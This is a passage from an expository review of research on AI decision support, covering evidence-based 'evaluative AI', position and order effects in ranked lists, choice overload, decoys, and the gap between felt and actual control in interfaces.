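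People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no significant difference to their criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. This conclusion goes a little far, because the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles.

The evidence that hypothesis-driven support avoids the shift is also weaker than it appears in the table. The estimate of −0.09 has a standard error of 0.06, so the true change could plausibly be between about −0.21 and +0.03. That range includes the −0.19 for a plain recommendation. The difference from recommendations plus explanations is much clearer.

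A lower criterion is not always bad. The baseline was +1.16, so people were very reluctant to say yes, and those who saw recommendations were only somewhat less reluctant. If sensitivity were 1, for example, lowering *c* from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the number of themes found from about 25 to 37 in every 100 real ones, and the number of false alarms from about 5 to 9 in every 100 absent ones. That is an improvement if the two mistakes are equally bad, but perhaps not if a false alarm means accusing an innocent person. I think the better argument for Miller's approach is that someone should choose this trade-off deliberately, whereas here the interface changed it without anyone noticing.

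### Whether evidence improves decisions

The best result for hypothesis-driven support comes from Le and colleagues. They asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw evidence for and against all three prices.

| What people saw | Brier score (lower is better) | Followed the model when it was wrong | Departed from the model when it was right |
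|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.290 | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the prediction only | 0.295 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.267 | 53% | 24% |

The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matched the outcomes. People who saw evidence for all three prices did significantly better on it than either of the other groups, and they took no longer.

However, the researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people doubt the model. A more accurate model could reverse the result. Suppose people accepted and rejected the model's predictions at the same rates as in the study, and everyone who rejected a wrong prediction found the right price. Evidence for all three prices would produce more correct answers than a recommendation only if the model was right less than about 76% of the time.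 If only half of them found the right price, the limit would be about 61%.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit. 375 people in Germany estimated how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income. The evaluative AI group could press buttons to see evidence for and against. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.230, compared with 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation and 0.200 for people with no help, but the differences between groups weren't significant. The evaluative group also took longer per decision than the recommendation group (51.7 seconds versus 41.2).

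Part of the explanation may be that only 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round, while Le and colleagues displayed it automatically. The task also had only two possible answers, so evidence for one was evidence against the other and participants had little to explore.

The extra time people need also depends on the number of decisions. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took 48.5 seconds with hypothesis-driven support and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. The difference hardly matters for a single diagnosis, but at the same rate, a recruiter with 400 applications would need more than two extra hours.

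### Tests with professionals

Miller designed the approach for experts, but most studies of experts are small. In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), 16 orthopaedic doctors looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays. After giving a first diagnosis, they saw similar past cases with and without fractures, but no advice. They changed 16 of 288 diagnoses, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. Their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which wasn't statistically significant. No group received a recommendation, so the study can't show whether giving evidence works better than giving a recommendation.

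A much larger study challenges the idea that less direct advice leads to better thinking. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An expert panel had already rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case. The AI recommended one treatment, listed two or three to consider, or listed one to three to avoid.

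Physicians chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time when the AI gave a single recommendation, 47.9% when it listed options to consider, 42.9% when it listed options to avoid and 47.1% with no AI. Only the difference between the recommendation and the options to avoid was significant. The result is surprising because always following the recommendations would have scored just 31.8%. Physicians often improved a weak recommendation by choosing a similar treatment, for instance by keeping the fluids and changing the blood pressure drugs.

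None of the three formats gave evidence for and against each option, so the study didn't test evaluative AI. But its results suggest that a single proposal can prompt people to think, as a first guess did for the best trainees in Rudolph's study. Several options can also be confusing. One physician wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

Other professionals have valued being able to check an AI system's output for themselves. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed the development of a system that estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy from a video for 18 months. At first, clinicians saw only a risk score. When one clinician was more worried about a baby than the score suggested she should be, she asked to see what in the video it was based on. The developers added a graph of the risk in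 each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could rewatch those stretches.

For one baby, the system gave a 76% risk of cerebral palsy when the clinicians thought the risk was low. The graph led them to watch the video again and do a further assessment. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely. Miller hopes people will use evidence this way, although the system also gave a risk score, and the study involved only nine babies and three clinicians.

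Pilots also seem to benefit from a mixture of evidence and recommendations. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 professional pilots decide where to divert a simulated flight. Some saw recommended airports, and others saw continuous hints about problems such as a wet runway, but no recommendation. The hints helped pilots think about things the system didn't cover, but pilots decided faster only when the system combined hints with recommendations.

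### Steering through the choice of evidence

A system can steer people without recommending an option, because it still selects the evidence they see. In the skin example, suppose the screen has room for only two signs. Scarring and bleeding together make basal cell carcinoma 88% likely, while bleeding and colour change make melanoma 69% likely. Showing either pair would be accurate, but the two pairs would lead a doctor to different diagnoses.

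The choice of options affects the evidence too. A weight of evidence compares one diagnosis with the others on the list. If the system dropped actinic keratosis from the list, the weight of bleeding as evidence for basal cell carcinoma would fall from 1.1 to 0.7, although nothing about the patient had changed.

The list may also leave out the diagnosis the doctor would have chosen. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see the AI's suggested diagnoses. They chose one from the list 84.2% of the time and went outside it in the remaining visits, about one in six. A hypothesis-driven system therefore needs to let people ask about diagnoses it rates as unlikely.

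People can also take evidence as a recommendation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) observed 25 physicians using several kinds of AI information about sepsis patients. One physician compared the predicted outcomes of two choices and concluded that the AI was "suggesting" diuretics.

Misleading evidence can be as persuasive as a wrong recommendation. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone chose medium, but the actual price was high.

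Showing the same signs for every option would prevent one-sided caveats like those of the chatbot that promoted sponsored books, but the system could still choose signs that favour one option. Designers could check for that by randomly varying which signs people see and measuring how much their choices change.

### Many options and open-ended tasks

Evidence for each option quickly becomes too much to read as the number of options and criteria grows. Three diagnoses with three signs each give a doctor nine items to consider, but 12 job applicants with ten criteria each give a recruiter 120, and 400 applicants give 4,000. With that many, the system would have to shortlist the applicants first, so the recruiter would again depend on its selection.

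Open-ended tasks don't fit the method well even when there are few options. How strongly a sign supports a diagnosis depends on how often it appears with the alternative diagnoses, but nobody can list all the alternatives to a draft letter. It is also unclear what counts as evidence for a draft, since a joke might be a reason to choose it for a birthday but reject it for a funeral.

Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI doesn't help people work out what they value. When someone is choosing between drafts of a letter, the system could instead point out how the drafts differ, for example that one apologises for a missed deadline and another doesn't mention it, and leave the writer to decide which is better.

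## How the order, number and variety of candidates change the pick

The disagreement among the four views is partly empirical, because they differ on how much presentation alone changes what people pick. If a candidate's place in the list hardly affects the pick, ranking a shortlist does little harm, but if the effect is large, the system's ranking settles many choices before the person has compared anything. Researchers have studied this for more than twenty years, mostly with search engines and shopping sites, and their estimates range from large effects to none.

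### Why click counts can't measure the effect of order

Click counts reflect quality as well as position, because systems tend to put better candidates first. The two were also hard to separate in a set of difficult science questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), where the right answer was always the first of four options. People picked the first option 38.2% of the time, but this doesn't show that they preferred it for its position, because it is also the share of questions they got right. On other question sets, where the order was random, they picked the first option 20.9% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected by chance.

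Researchers avoid this problem by shuffling the list or by moving a single candidate.

### Swapped search results

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the Greyhound bus route map. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more often. Either the first result was usually better, or the students trusted Google's ranking.

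Researchers showed each of 22 students one of three versions of a Google results page: Google's order, that order with the top two results swapped, or that order reversed. None of the students suspected that the results had been manipulated. Separate judges decided which results looked more relevant to each question.

On 60 of the normal and swapped pages, one of the top two results was more relevant than the other and the student clicked only one of them. Students clicked the more relevant result on 34 of 36 pages (94%) when it came first and on 9 of 24 (38%) when it came second. If position had no effect, the two percentages would be about the same.

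Students with the reversed page partly made up for the order by looking further down, and the average rank of the results they clicked went from 2.7 to 4.0. But they clicked less often, and on less relevant results. The experiment was small, and the judges disagreed on one comparison in six, so the 94% and 38% figures are rough.

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) concluded that position strongly biased students' choices, even toward less relevant results. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski) repeated the test in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. The result Google ranked first got up to 80% of first clicks when shown at the top of the page, about 55% in second place and still about 50% at the very bottom, a drop of around 30 percentage points.

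Schultheiß and colleagues found that a search result's position had more influence than its relevance on where students looked, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. The study may overstate the role of relevance for two reasons. Most of the students were taking subjects related to library and information studies, so they may have searched unusually well. The students also rated the results' relevance after each task, and people may give high ratings to whatever they have just chosen.

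### Hotels in random order

In a much larger experiment, the travel site Expedia showed some visitors its usual ranking of hotels and others a random one. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed the resulting 166,036 searches.

In the random lists, visitors were more likely to click on hotels near the top, but once they had opened a hotel's page, its position did not affect whether they booked it. In Expedia's own ranking, higher-ranked hotels also got more bookings per click, presumably because Expedia had put better hotels near the top.

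Ursu estimated that moving down one place in the list cost the visitor the equivalent of $2.64 on average. Earlier studies that didn't randomize the order had mostly found larger effects, up to $35 per place.

Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, used the same data to study which hotels gain most from a high position. The average hotel got a click 4.39% of the time. Moving it from the middle of a typical list of 26 hotels to the top raised its chance of a click by 1.82 percentage points, or about 40%. Its chance of a booking rose by a similar proportion, from a base of 0.27%.

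Some hotels gained almost nothing from moving up the list, while others gained nearly twice the average. Cheap hotels gained more than expensive ones, and hotels people generally liked gained more than those they didn't. Customers look at a poor hotel at the top and pass over it, but a good hotel near the bottom loses bookings from customers who don't scroll that far.

An operator that wants more bookings therefore has a reason to put good hotels first. Greminger simulated rankings designed to maximise bookings, revenue or benefit to customers, and each improved all three over both random order and Expedia's own ranking. This is evidence that a ranking designed for profit can also benefit users. The result depends on the model, though, because other researchers using the same data found larger conflicts between revenue and customers' interests. The simulations also leave out sponsored places,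 where a seller can pay to put a worse hotel on top.

### Search rankings and voters

The most disputed experiments on order concern elections. In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with more than 4,500 people in the United States and India. In the American experiments, participants read short descriptions of two candidates from a past Australian election, then researched them for up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine. Everyone had the same 30 web pages, spread over five pages of results. One group saw the pages favouring one candidate first, another saw those favouring the opponent first, and a third saw a mixed order.

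Support for the favoured candidate rose by 37% to 63% after one session. These are relative increases, so if 50 people in 100 supported a candidate beforehand, a 37% increase would bring the number to 68 or 69. Epstein and Robertson reported that biased rankings could raise support by more than 20% among undecided voters in India's 2014 general election, who already knew the candidates.

Noticing the bias didn't seem to protect people from it. In one experiment, 45% of those who noticed it moved toward the favoured candidate, compared with 36% of those who didn't. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that noticing the bias made people more likely to move.

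Epstein concluded that a search company could decide close elections, and accused Google of favouring Hillary Clinton in 2016. Google denied manipulating its rankings. The experiments can't settle that dispute, because they show how a deliberately biased ranking can affect undecided people in one sitting. Most American participants also had no other information about Australian politicians, while real voters hear from friends, newspapers and the other campaign.

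The experiments show that order can change what people believe as well as what they click. Participants probably spent most of their time on the first pages of results, where all the arguments favored the same side. For someone who reads only ten of 30 documents, the order largely determines which evidence they see.

### Why people pick from the top

People usually start at the top of a list, and many stop before they reach the bottom. Joachims and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they looked through search results and found that 43% of clicks on the first result came before the student had looked at the second. Attention dropped sharply after the sixth result, roughly where students had to start scrolling. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007) found that when the page people needed was low in the results, they took longer to search and were less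 likely to find it.

A simple model shows how much of the effect comes from stopping early. Suppose a list has four candidates, and each has a 30% chance of being good enough for a particular person, regardless of its position. Some people take the first candidate that is good enough. Others look at all four and pick the best, if any are good enough.

| Place in the list | Takes the first adequate one | Compares all four |
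|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 19% |
| 2 | 21% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 19% |
| 4 | 10% | 19% |
| No pick | 24% | 24% |

People who stop looking through the candidates early are three times as likely to pick the first as the fourth. They do so because they don't get to the others, not because they trust the system's ranking or rate the first candidate more highly.

People may also take a high rank as a sign of quality. Joachims and colleagues favoured this explanation because students looked at the top two results about equally often but still preferred the first. Other evidence suggests the signal is weak. In *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), people were more likely to click accurate results that ranked higher, but they didn't rate them as more trustworthy.

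Ursu tested the two explanations using advertisements that Expedia often inserted at certain places in its lists. Each advertisement offered an unnamed hotel at a discount and pushed the hotels below it down a place. People clicked on those hotels less, even though the advertisement revealed nothing about their quality. Ursu concluded that rank affects clicks through the effort of searching and not through people's expectations. The advertisement may also have distracted people, which would weaken that conclusion.

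Greminger models the same visitors differently, as people who see a few hotels, then decide whether scrolling further is worth the effort, partly by guessing how good the next hotels will be. Greminger finds that this model fits the data only if people expect hotels further down to be worse. The two accounts can be reconciled, since someone may stop scrolling because they assume the list gets worse, but still judge every hotel they open on its merits. For an AI shortlist, that would mean that a high position does more to make people look at a candidate than to make them approve of it.

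The order of information can affect people's opinions. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read user reviews of a product and an AI-written summary. The summary had more influence on their attitudes and their intention to buy the product when they read it first. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. This is closer to anchoring than to a position effect, because everyone saw both and only the sequence changed.

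### When everything fits on one screen

Most AI systems that offer proposals show only a few. A person can see three or four candidates without scrolling, and can compare four pictures at a glance. The first picture should then have little advantage, unless the person believes the system put its best one there.

The quiz results fit this expectation. The options were short, everyone could see all four, and people had no reason to think that the first was more likely to be right. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, placing sponsored books first also made little difference, although those lists were longer. The chat showed books in a row that people could swipe through, and *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) argues that established assumptions about web search don't hold in such layouts.

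Even when every option fits on the screen, some may go unread. Three drafts of a long report, or three 20-step plans from a programming agent, take effort to compare. A busy person may read the first, find it acceptable and stop, as in the left-hand column of the table. Joachims and colleagues found their strongest effect between the top two results, which were both visible.

Order matters a lot when each candidate takes effort to inspect, the list is long and people think the ranking means something. It matters little when people can quickly take in all the candidates and tell them apart. These differences explain much of the variation between studies. Even in long lists, a clearly better candidate can partly overcome a bad position. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) found that when a digital library shuffled its recommendations, the top places still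 got more clicks, but the most relevant item raised the click rate of whichever place it appeared in by 29% on average.

Layout can matter as much as order. Edelman and Lai (2016), in *Design of Search Engine Services*, compared similar searches in which Google did or did not display its own Flight Search service prominently. The prominent display increased clicks on paid advertisements by more than half and reduced clicks on ordinary results by about the same number. An AI interface that gives one candidate a large card and the others a line of text may have a similar effect, whatever their order.

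### People compared with language models

An AI model often helps decide which candidates a person sees, so it also matters whether the model favors certain positions in a list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* compared this tendency in models and people. Agents running on 13 models each saw 48 song titles in random order and chose four to examine. Most models chose about equally from every part of the list. Only two small or older models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, modestly favored titles near the top, while people favored early titles much more strongly.

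The human data came from the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people sampled unfamiliar songs and could download the ones they liked. On average, they listened to fewer than four of the 48 songs. The researchers suggest that people can't process so many titles, while a language model can read all 48 without tiring. The comparison is approximate because the models read lyrics and people listened to recordings.

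In the Music Lab data, ordering songs by earlier choices also went with a weaker link between their final popularity and their independent appeal, meaning their popularity among people who had no information about others' choices. In one version, people saw how often others had downloaded each song, but the songs appeared in a randomly arranged grid. Final popularity correlated at 0.74 with independent appeal. In another version, the songs appeared in a list with the most downloaded first, and the correlation fell to 0.56. The first 30 people's downloads became a better guide to later choices (0.72) than independent appeal. The layout changed as well as the order, so the order may not account for the whole difference.

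The order of options can affect which one a language model picks. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a version of Qwen chose the best image for a prompt from sets of four. Each image appeared once in each position, so if order had no effect, the model would have picked each position 25% of the time. It picked the first 52.5% of the time and the last 12.8%. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models chose between two possible improvements to an AI system. Order had almost no effect on GPT-5.6-Terra, but Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in nearly half of the decisive comparisons when the researchers swapped the options.

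If a system uses a model like these to choose which images or drafts a person sees, the order of the candidates can determine which ones the model shortlists. Shuffling the shortlist wouldn't restore a good image that the model had passed over because it came fourth.

### How many candidates to show

Changing the number of candidates can also influence picks. In a 2000 experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam-tasting table in a grocery shop. About 30% of the people who stopped at a display of six jams later bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. Psychologists call this choice overload, where people with too many options put off choosing, or choose and feel less satisfied.

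Later experiments often failed to reproduce choice overload, the harmful effect of having too many options. A 2010 meta-analysis by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was almost zero, but results varied widely, with more options helping in some experiments and hurting in others.

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman tried to explain the differences in 2015, using 99 results from 7,202 participants. They found that overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, when the decision was difficult (for example, because of time pressure), when people weren't sure what they wanted, and when they wanted to choose with little effort. The two meta-analyses are compatible, since effects that are positive in some conditions and negative in others can average to zero.

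Overload matters for generative AI because a model can produce 20 drafts almost as easily as two. Twenty long drafts of a delicate letter meet most of the conditions for overload, though 20 colour schemes may meet none. In answer tasks, people choosing from prediction sets also tended to be less accurate when the sets were longer.

Extra candidates also add less and less. Suppose each candidate's value to the person is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the others, and the person can recognise the best. The best of *n* candidates is then worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average: 0.50 for one candidate, 0.67 for two, 0.80 for four and 0.89 for eight. If looking at each candidate costs the person *c* on the same scale, the net benefit is:

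net benefit = *n*/(*n* + 1) − *cn*

The net benefit of showing *n* options is highest when *n* is about 1/√*c* − 1, where *c* is the effort of examining one option. If *c* is 0.04 for reading a draft and 0.01 for looking at an image, the best numbers are four drafts and nine images. People don't always recognise the best option, and a designer can only estimate *c*, but the formula shows why a grid of images can reasonably include more options than a list of drafts.

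### One writing suggestion or several

In a 2021 study by Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 156 people wrote emails with no suggestions, or with one, three or six suggested phrases shown at a time. Seeing several at once gave people more ideas but made writing less efficient, because they had to stop and read the suggestions. People who weren't native English speakers benefited more from having several.

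In *Choice Over Control*, a 2023 study by Dang and colleagues, 129 people wrote short texts with GPT-3 and were shown either one or three suggested continuations. Some could also type instructions to the model. When people had both three suggestions and an instruction box, they preferred choosing a suggestion to writing instructions.

Both studies used models much weaker than today's. Better suggestions would probably save people more writing, but would take just as long to read. Neither study tested whether several suggestions steer people less than one does. Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues found that single biased suggestions changed people's opinions. A useful follow-up would test whether adding a suggestion from the other side reduces that shift. Adding two more from the same side seems unlikely to help.

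### Varied sets and the pull of the middle

In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Huiyang Chen and Keqing Jiao found that people shown varied designs mostly chose from the middle of the range. Offering varied candidates may therefore give people less of a real choice than it seems to.

They made posters by hand to imitate AI-generated variations and arranged them on a scale from very plain (−3) to very busy (+3). Fifty people each saw 16 sets of eight posters in random positions and picked their favourite from each set. The varied sets covered the whole scale, with two posters at its midpoint. The similar sets contained only posters between −1 and +1.

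In the varied sets, people chose one of the two central posters 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In the similar sets, they did so 34% of the time. People gave much the same reasons for choosing central posters as for choosing others, so they don't seem to have been aiming for the middle. Chen and Jiao suggest that people automatically form an impression of the average of a group of pictures, and that this impression then acts as an anchor.

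The comparison between 56% and 34% is weaker than it looks because the similar sets had four posters at the centre of the scale, and the researchers counted only two of them. The other six posters received 66% of the picks, an average of 11% each. If the two uncounted central posters each got that average, central posters received 56% of the picks in both kinds of set.

People may also simply like moderately busy posters. The middle of every set was the middle of the whole scale, so the experiment can't separate a pull toward the centre of the set from a general taste for moderate designs. A set from 0 to +3, with a busier poster in the middle, would help. If picks moved to that poster, the set would be influencing people.

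Other research does suggest that sets can have this influence. Chen and Jiao cite the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it falls between two others. A company could use this effect to steer people toward a $60 plan by having its system show that plan between a $30 plan and a $120 plan that the company doesn't expect anyone to buy.

### Near-duplicates and decoys

A set of options can also look more varied than it is, and near-duplicates can change which option gets the most picks. Suppose half of all writers want a formal letter and half want a friendly one, and the system offers one draft of each. Each draft gets 50% of the picks. The system then adds a second, nearly identical friendly draft. If the writers know what they want, the formal draft still gets 50% and the friendly drafts get 25% each, so the formal draft becomes the most popular. If the writers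 have no preference and pick at random, each draft gets 33%, so the two friendly drafts together get 67%.

The system can steer undecided people toward a style by offering several versions of it. *What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how the mix of candidates affects hiring choices. More than 4,900 people each chose four of eight applicants to recommend to a friend. The researchers randomly assigned male and female names to the same profiles and varied how many of the eight were women. For some jobs with a mostly male or mostly female workforce, showing equal numbers of men and women removed the imbalance in people's choices. For nannies and obstetrician-gynaecologists, even a heavily unequal list didn't fully correct the imbalance. Peng and colleagues conclude that people have persistent preferences about gender in those jobs.

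Near-duplicates also waste effort. Suppose a system shows eight drafts that are copies of only two different ones, and reading each draft subtracts 0.04 in the formula above. The best draft is worth 0.67 on average, and reading all eight subtracts 0.32, which leaves 0.35. A single draft would leave 0.46, and the two different drafts alone would leave 0.59.

A decoy is a candidate that few people pick but that makes a similar one look better. Suppose one flight costs $300 and takes nine hours, while another costs $450 and takes six. The system then adds a third that costs $480 and takes six and a half hours. This flight is worse than the $450 one on both counts but still faster than the $300 one. Adding it gives people an easy reason to prefer the $450 flight. Huber, Payne and Puto described this effect in 1982. It can't happen if each person has a fixed order of preference, because adding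 an option can then only take picks away from the others.

In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin found that the decoy effect mostly disappeared when people experienced a product directly, or when a picture replaced even one of the numbers describing it. A decoy is therefore more likely to influence someone comparing flights or scored job applicants in a table than someone choosing from a grid of images.

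A system can produce a decoy by accident, for instance by proposing a plan and then a slightly worse version of it. The basic test for steering, shuffling the list, wouldn't detect the decoy because it stays in the list. To find its effect, a designer has to remove the decoy and see how people divide their picks among the remaining options.

### What a designer can predict

A designer can estimate the direction of these effects from the task, the length of the list and what the person already knows. Some of the predictions below go beyond the experiments, since few researchers have studied order or variety with AI-generated candidates.

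| Task | Order | Number | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from four images, with a clear idea in mind | Little effect | Room for several more | Near-duplicates do little harm |
| Choosing from three long drafts in a hurry | The first gains if people stop reading early | Few is better | Near-duplicates waste reading time |
| Choosing from 50 hotels | Good options near the bottom lose most | Few people reach the end | Decoys can work if people compare numbers |
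| Choosing from 12 applicants, unsure what the job needs | Early applicants gain, especially if people trust the ranking | Overload is possible | Picks tend to follow the mix on the list |

Knowing what one wants is probably the best protection against the effects of number and variety. Someone who wants a formal letter isn't tempted by a second friendly draft, and Chernev and colleagues found less overload among people with clear preferences. Clear preferences protect less against order, because a person can't recognise the right candidate without looking at it. An experienced recruiter who reads only the first five applications will miss the best applicant if that person is sixth.

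The size of an effect is much harder to predict. Even within one experiment on one website, moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised the click rate by more than three percentage points for some hotels and by almost nothing for others.

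## Whether feeling in control means being in control

The four views also differ on how much the final pick matters. Someone who chooses one of three drafts may feel that they determined the outcome, which is called felt control. Actual control is how much the outcome varies with their judgment. If the two usually go together, a designer can check whether an interface respects people's judgment by asking them. Otherwise, a satisfied user may have had very little influence on the result.

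### Measuring each kind of control

Researchers measure felt control with questionnaires. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2023) asked people how much they agreed that "I could influence the final headlines for the news articles". *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) used two statements about a social media feed. One was "I felt in control", and the other was the opposite idea, that forces beyond the person's control had produced the feed.

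Answers to those two statements should have matched closely once the second was reverse-scored, but they correlated at only 0.36. Hsu and colleagues suggest that some people meant they could have changed the feed, while others meant they had succeeded in changing it. Someone who changed nothing can therefore still score high.

Measuring actual control takes an experiment. One way is to give people different reasons to prefer an option, show everyone the same candidates in the same way, and see how much the outcomes differ:

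actual control over A = P(person ends up with A | their judgment favours A) − P(person ends up with A | their judgment favours something else)

Suppose that, in an experiment, a writing assistant offers every writer a formal draft and a friendly one. The experimenters tell half the writers that the recipient dislikes informality, and the other half that the recipient enjoys it. If 85% of the first group and 25% of the second send the formal draft, the writers' judgment changed the outcome by 60 percentage points. If the assistant instead offers three friendly drafts, nobody can send a formal one, so the writers have no actual control over the tone, even though each of them chose freely among the drafts.

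Those writers still control the wording, so whether they are in control depends on which differences matter. Control is also separate from accuracy, since a doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis has plenty of control. To test for steering, researchers instead change how the options are presented and compare what similar people choose.

Felt and actual control can combine in four ways:

| | Outcome depends on the person's judgment | Outcome hardly depends on it |
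|---|---|---|
| Person feels in control | A writer freely rewrites the system's draft | A reader moves a slider that only shuffles the feed |
| Person doesn't feel in control | A doctor resents a strict shortlist of two diagnoses, but decides between them from their own knowledge | A drone overseer can only approve the one action the system allows |

None of the experiments below measured actual control directly, but their designs put limits on how large it could have been.

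### One, two, four or six actions

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested the last of these cases. Their 274 online participants each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. Near the end of each video, the drone had a problem such as strong wind or a low battery. The participant then had seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing. Everyone saw six actions, but a simulated AI left one, two, four or all six selectable and greyed out the rest.

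In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. People who could select only one action therefore made the best and fastest decisions. The other three groups didn't differ significantly from each other in accuracy or speed.

After rounds 1, 5, 9 and 10, participants rated their autonomy and the meaningfulness of the task from 1 to 7. The averages below are calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model.

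| Selectable actions | Autonomy, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Meaningfulness, round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Two | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Four | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Six | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

Over the whole experiment, people with one action felt significantly less autonomous than each of the other groups. They also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. Both gaps were small after the first round and larger later. The meaningfulness gap kept widening, but the autonomy gap between one action and two peaked at about one point after round 5 and had halved by the end.

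The final round is hard to interpret because the researchers made the drone's crash unavoidable. It was probably the first crash for people who had only been approving correct advice, and that alone may have lowered their ratings.

The ratings in the top row are also strikingly high for people who could only approve the AI's choice or let the drone crash. They rated their autonomy close to the middle of the scale.

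Among people who had a choice, each extra point of felt autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more correct decisions. This doesn't show that feeling autonomous improves judgment. Participants learned whether they had saved the drone before they filled in the questionnaire, so success may have made them feel autonomous.

The experiment can't show that removing choices improves decisions in general, because the advice was always right until the last round. The participants also weren't experts, nothing real was at stake, and they spent only about ten minutes with the system. A professional who approves an AI's choices every day for a year might react much more strongly, or might get used to it.

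### What a token second option could do

People felt much more autonomous with two options than with one, but not significantly more with four or six than with two. A designer who mainly wants people to accept a system could therefore add a second option that nobody would sensibly choose, such as a plan much worse than the system's top-ranked one. People would then have something to reject, but the outcome would be almost the same as if they had no choice.

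This is an inference, since Faas and colleagues didn't test it. Their wrong options were tempting, and people in an earlier study had often picked them, so choosing well took judgment. An obviously bad option might not make anyone feel autonomous. The paper also doesn't report whether people with two options were more willing to use the system. Faas and colleagues do, however, warn against "pseudo-choices".

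Hotel recommendations provide a hint that the trick could work. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 work by Taylor on an algorithm that recommended rooms based on people's earlier searches and purchases. People accepted the algorithm more readily when it added some less suitable offers for them to choose from.

### Permission to make small changes

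Forecasting experiments give much stronger evidence that a little control makes people accept a system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants predicted students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could use a statistical model, but learned that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, they chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them slightly.

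Gubaydullina and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with share prices. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, used bicycle rentals. The results were remarkably consistent:

| Experiment | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose it when they could adjust it | Largest adjustment allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first study | 32% | 76% | 10 percentiles |
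| Dietvorst and colleagues, second study | 47% | 68% | 2 percentiles |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 44% | 69% | €5 |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% | 50 bicycles |

The amount of control made little difference to whether people chose the model. In Dietvorst and colleagues' second study, 68% of those who could adjust its forecasts by up to two percentiles chose it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to five and 71% of those who could adjust them by up to ten.

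A two-percentile limit gives people very little actual control. In the first study, people who forecast without seeing the model's answers differed from them by 18.7 percentiles on average. Someone allowed to move a forecast by two percentiles could close only about a ninth of that gap. People with this limit moved the forecasts by just 1.3 percentiles on average.

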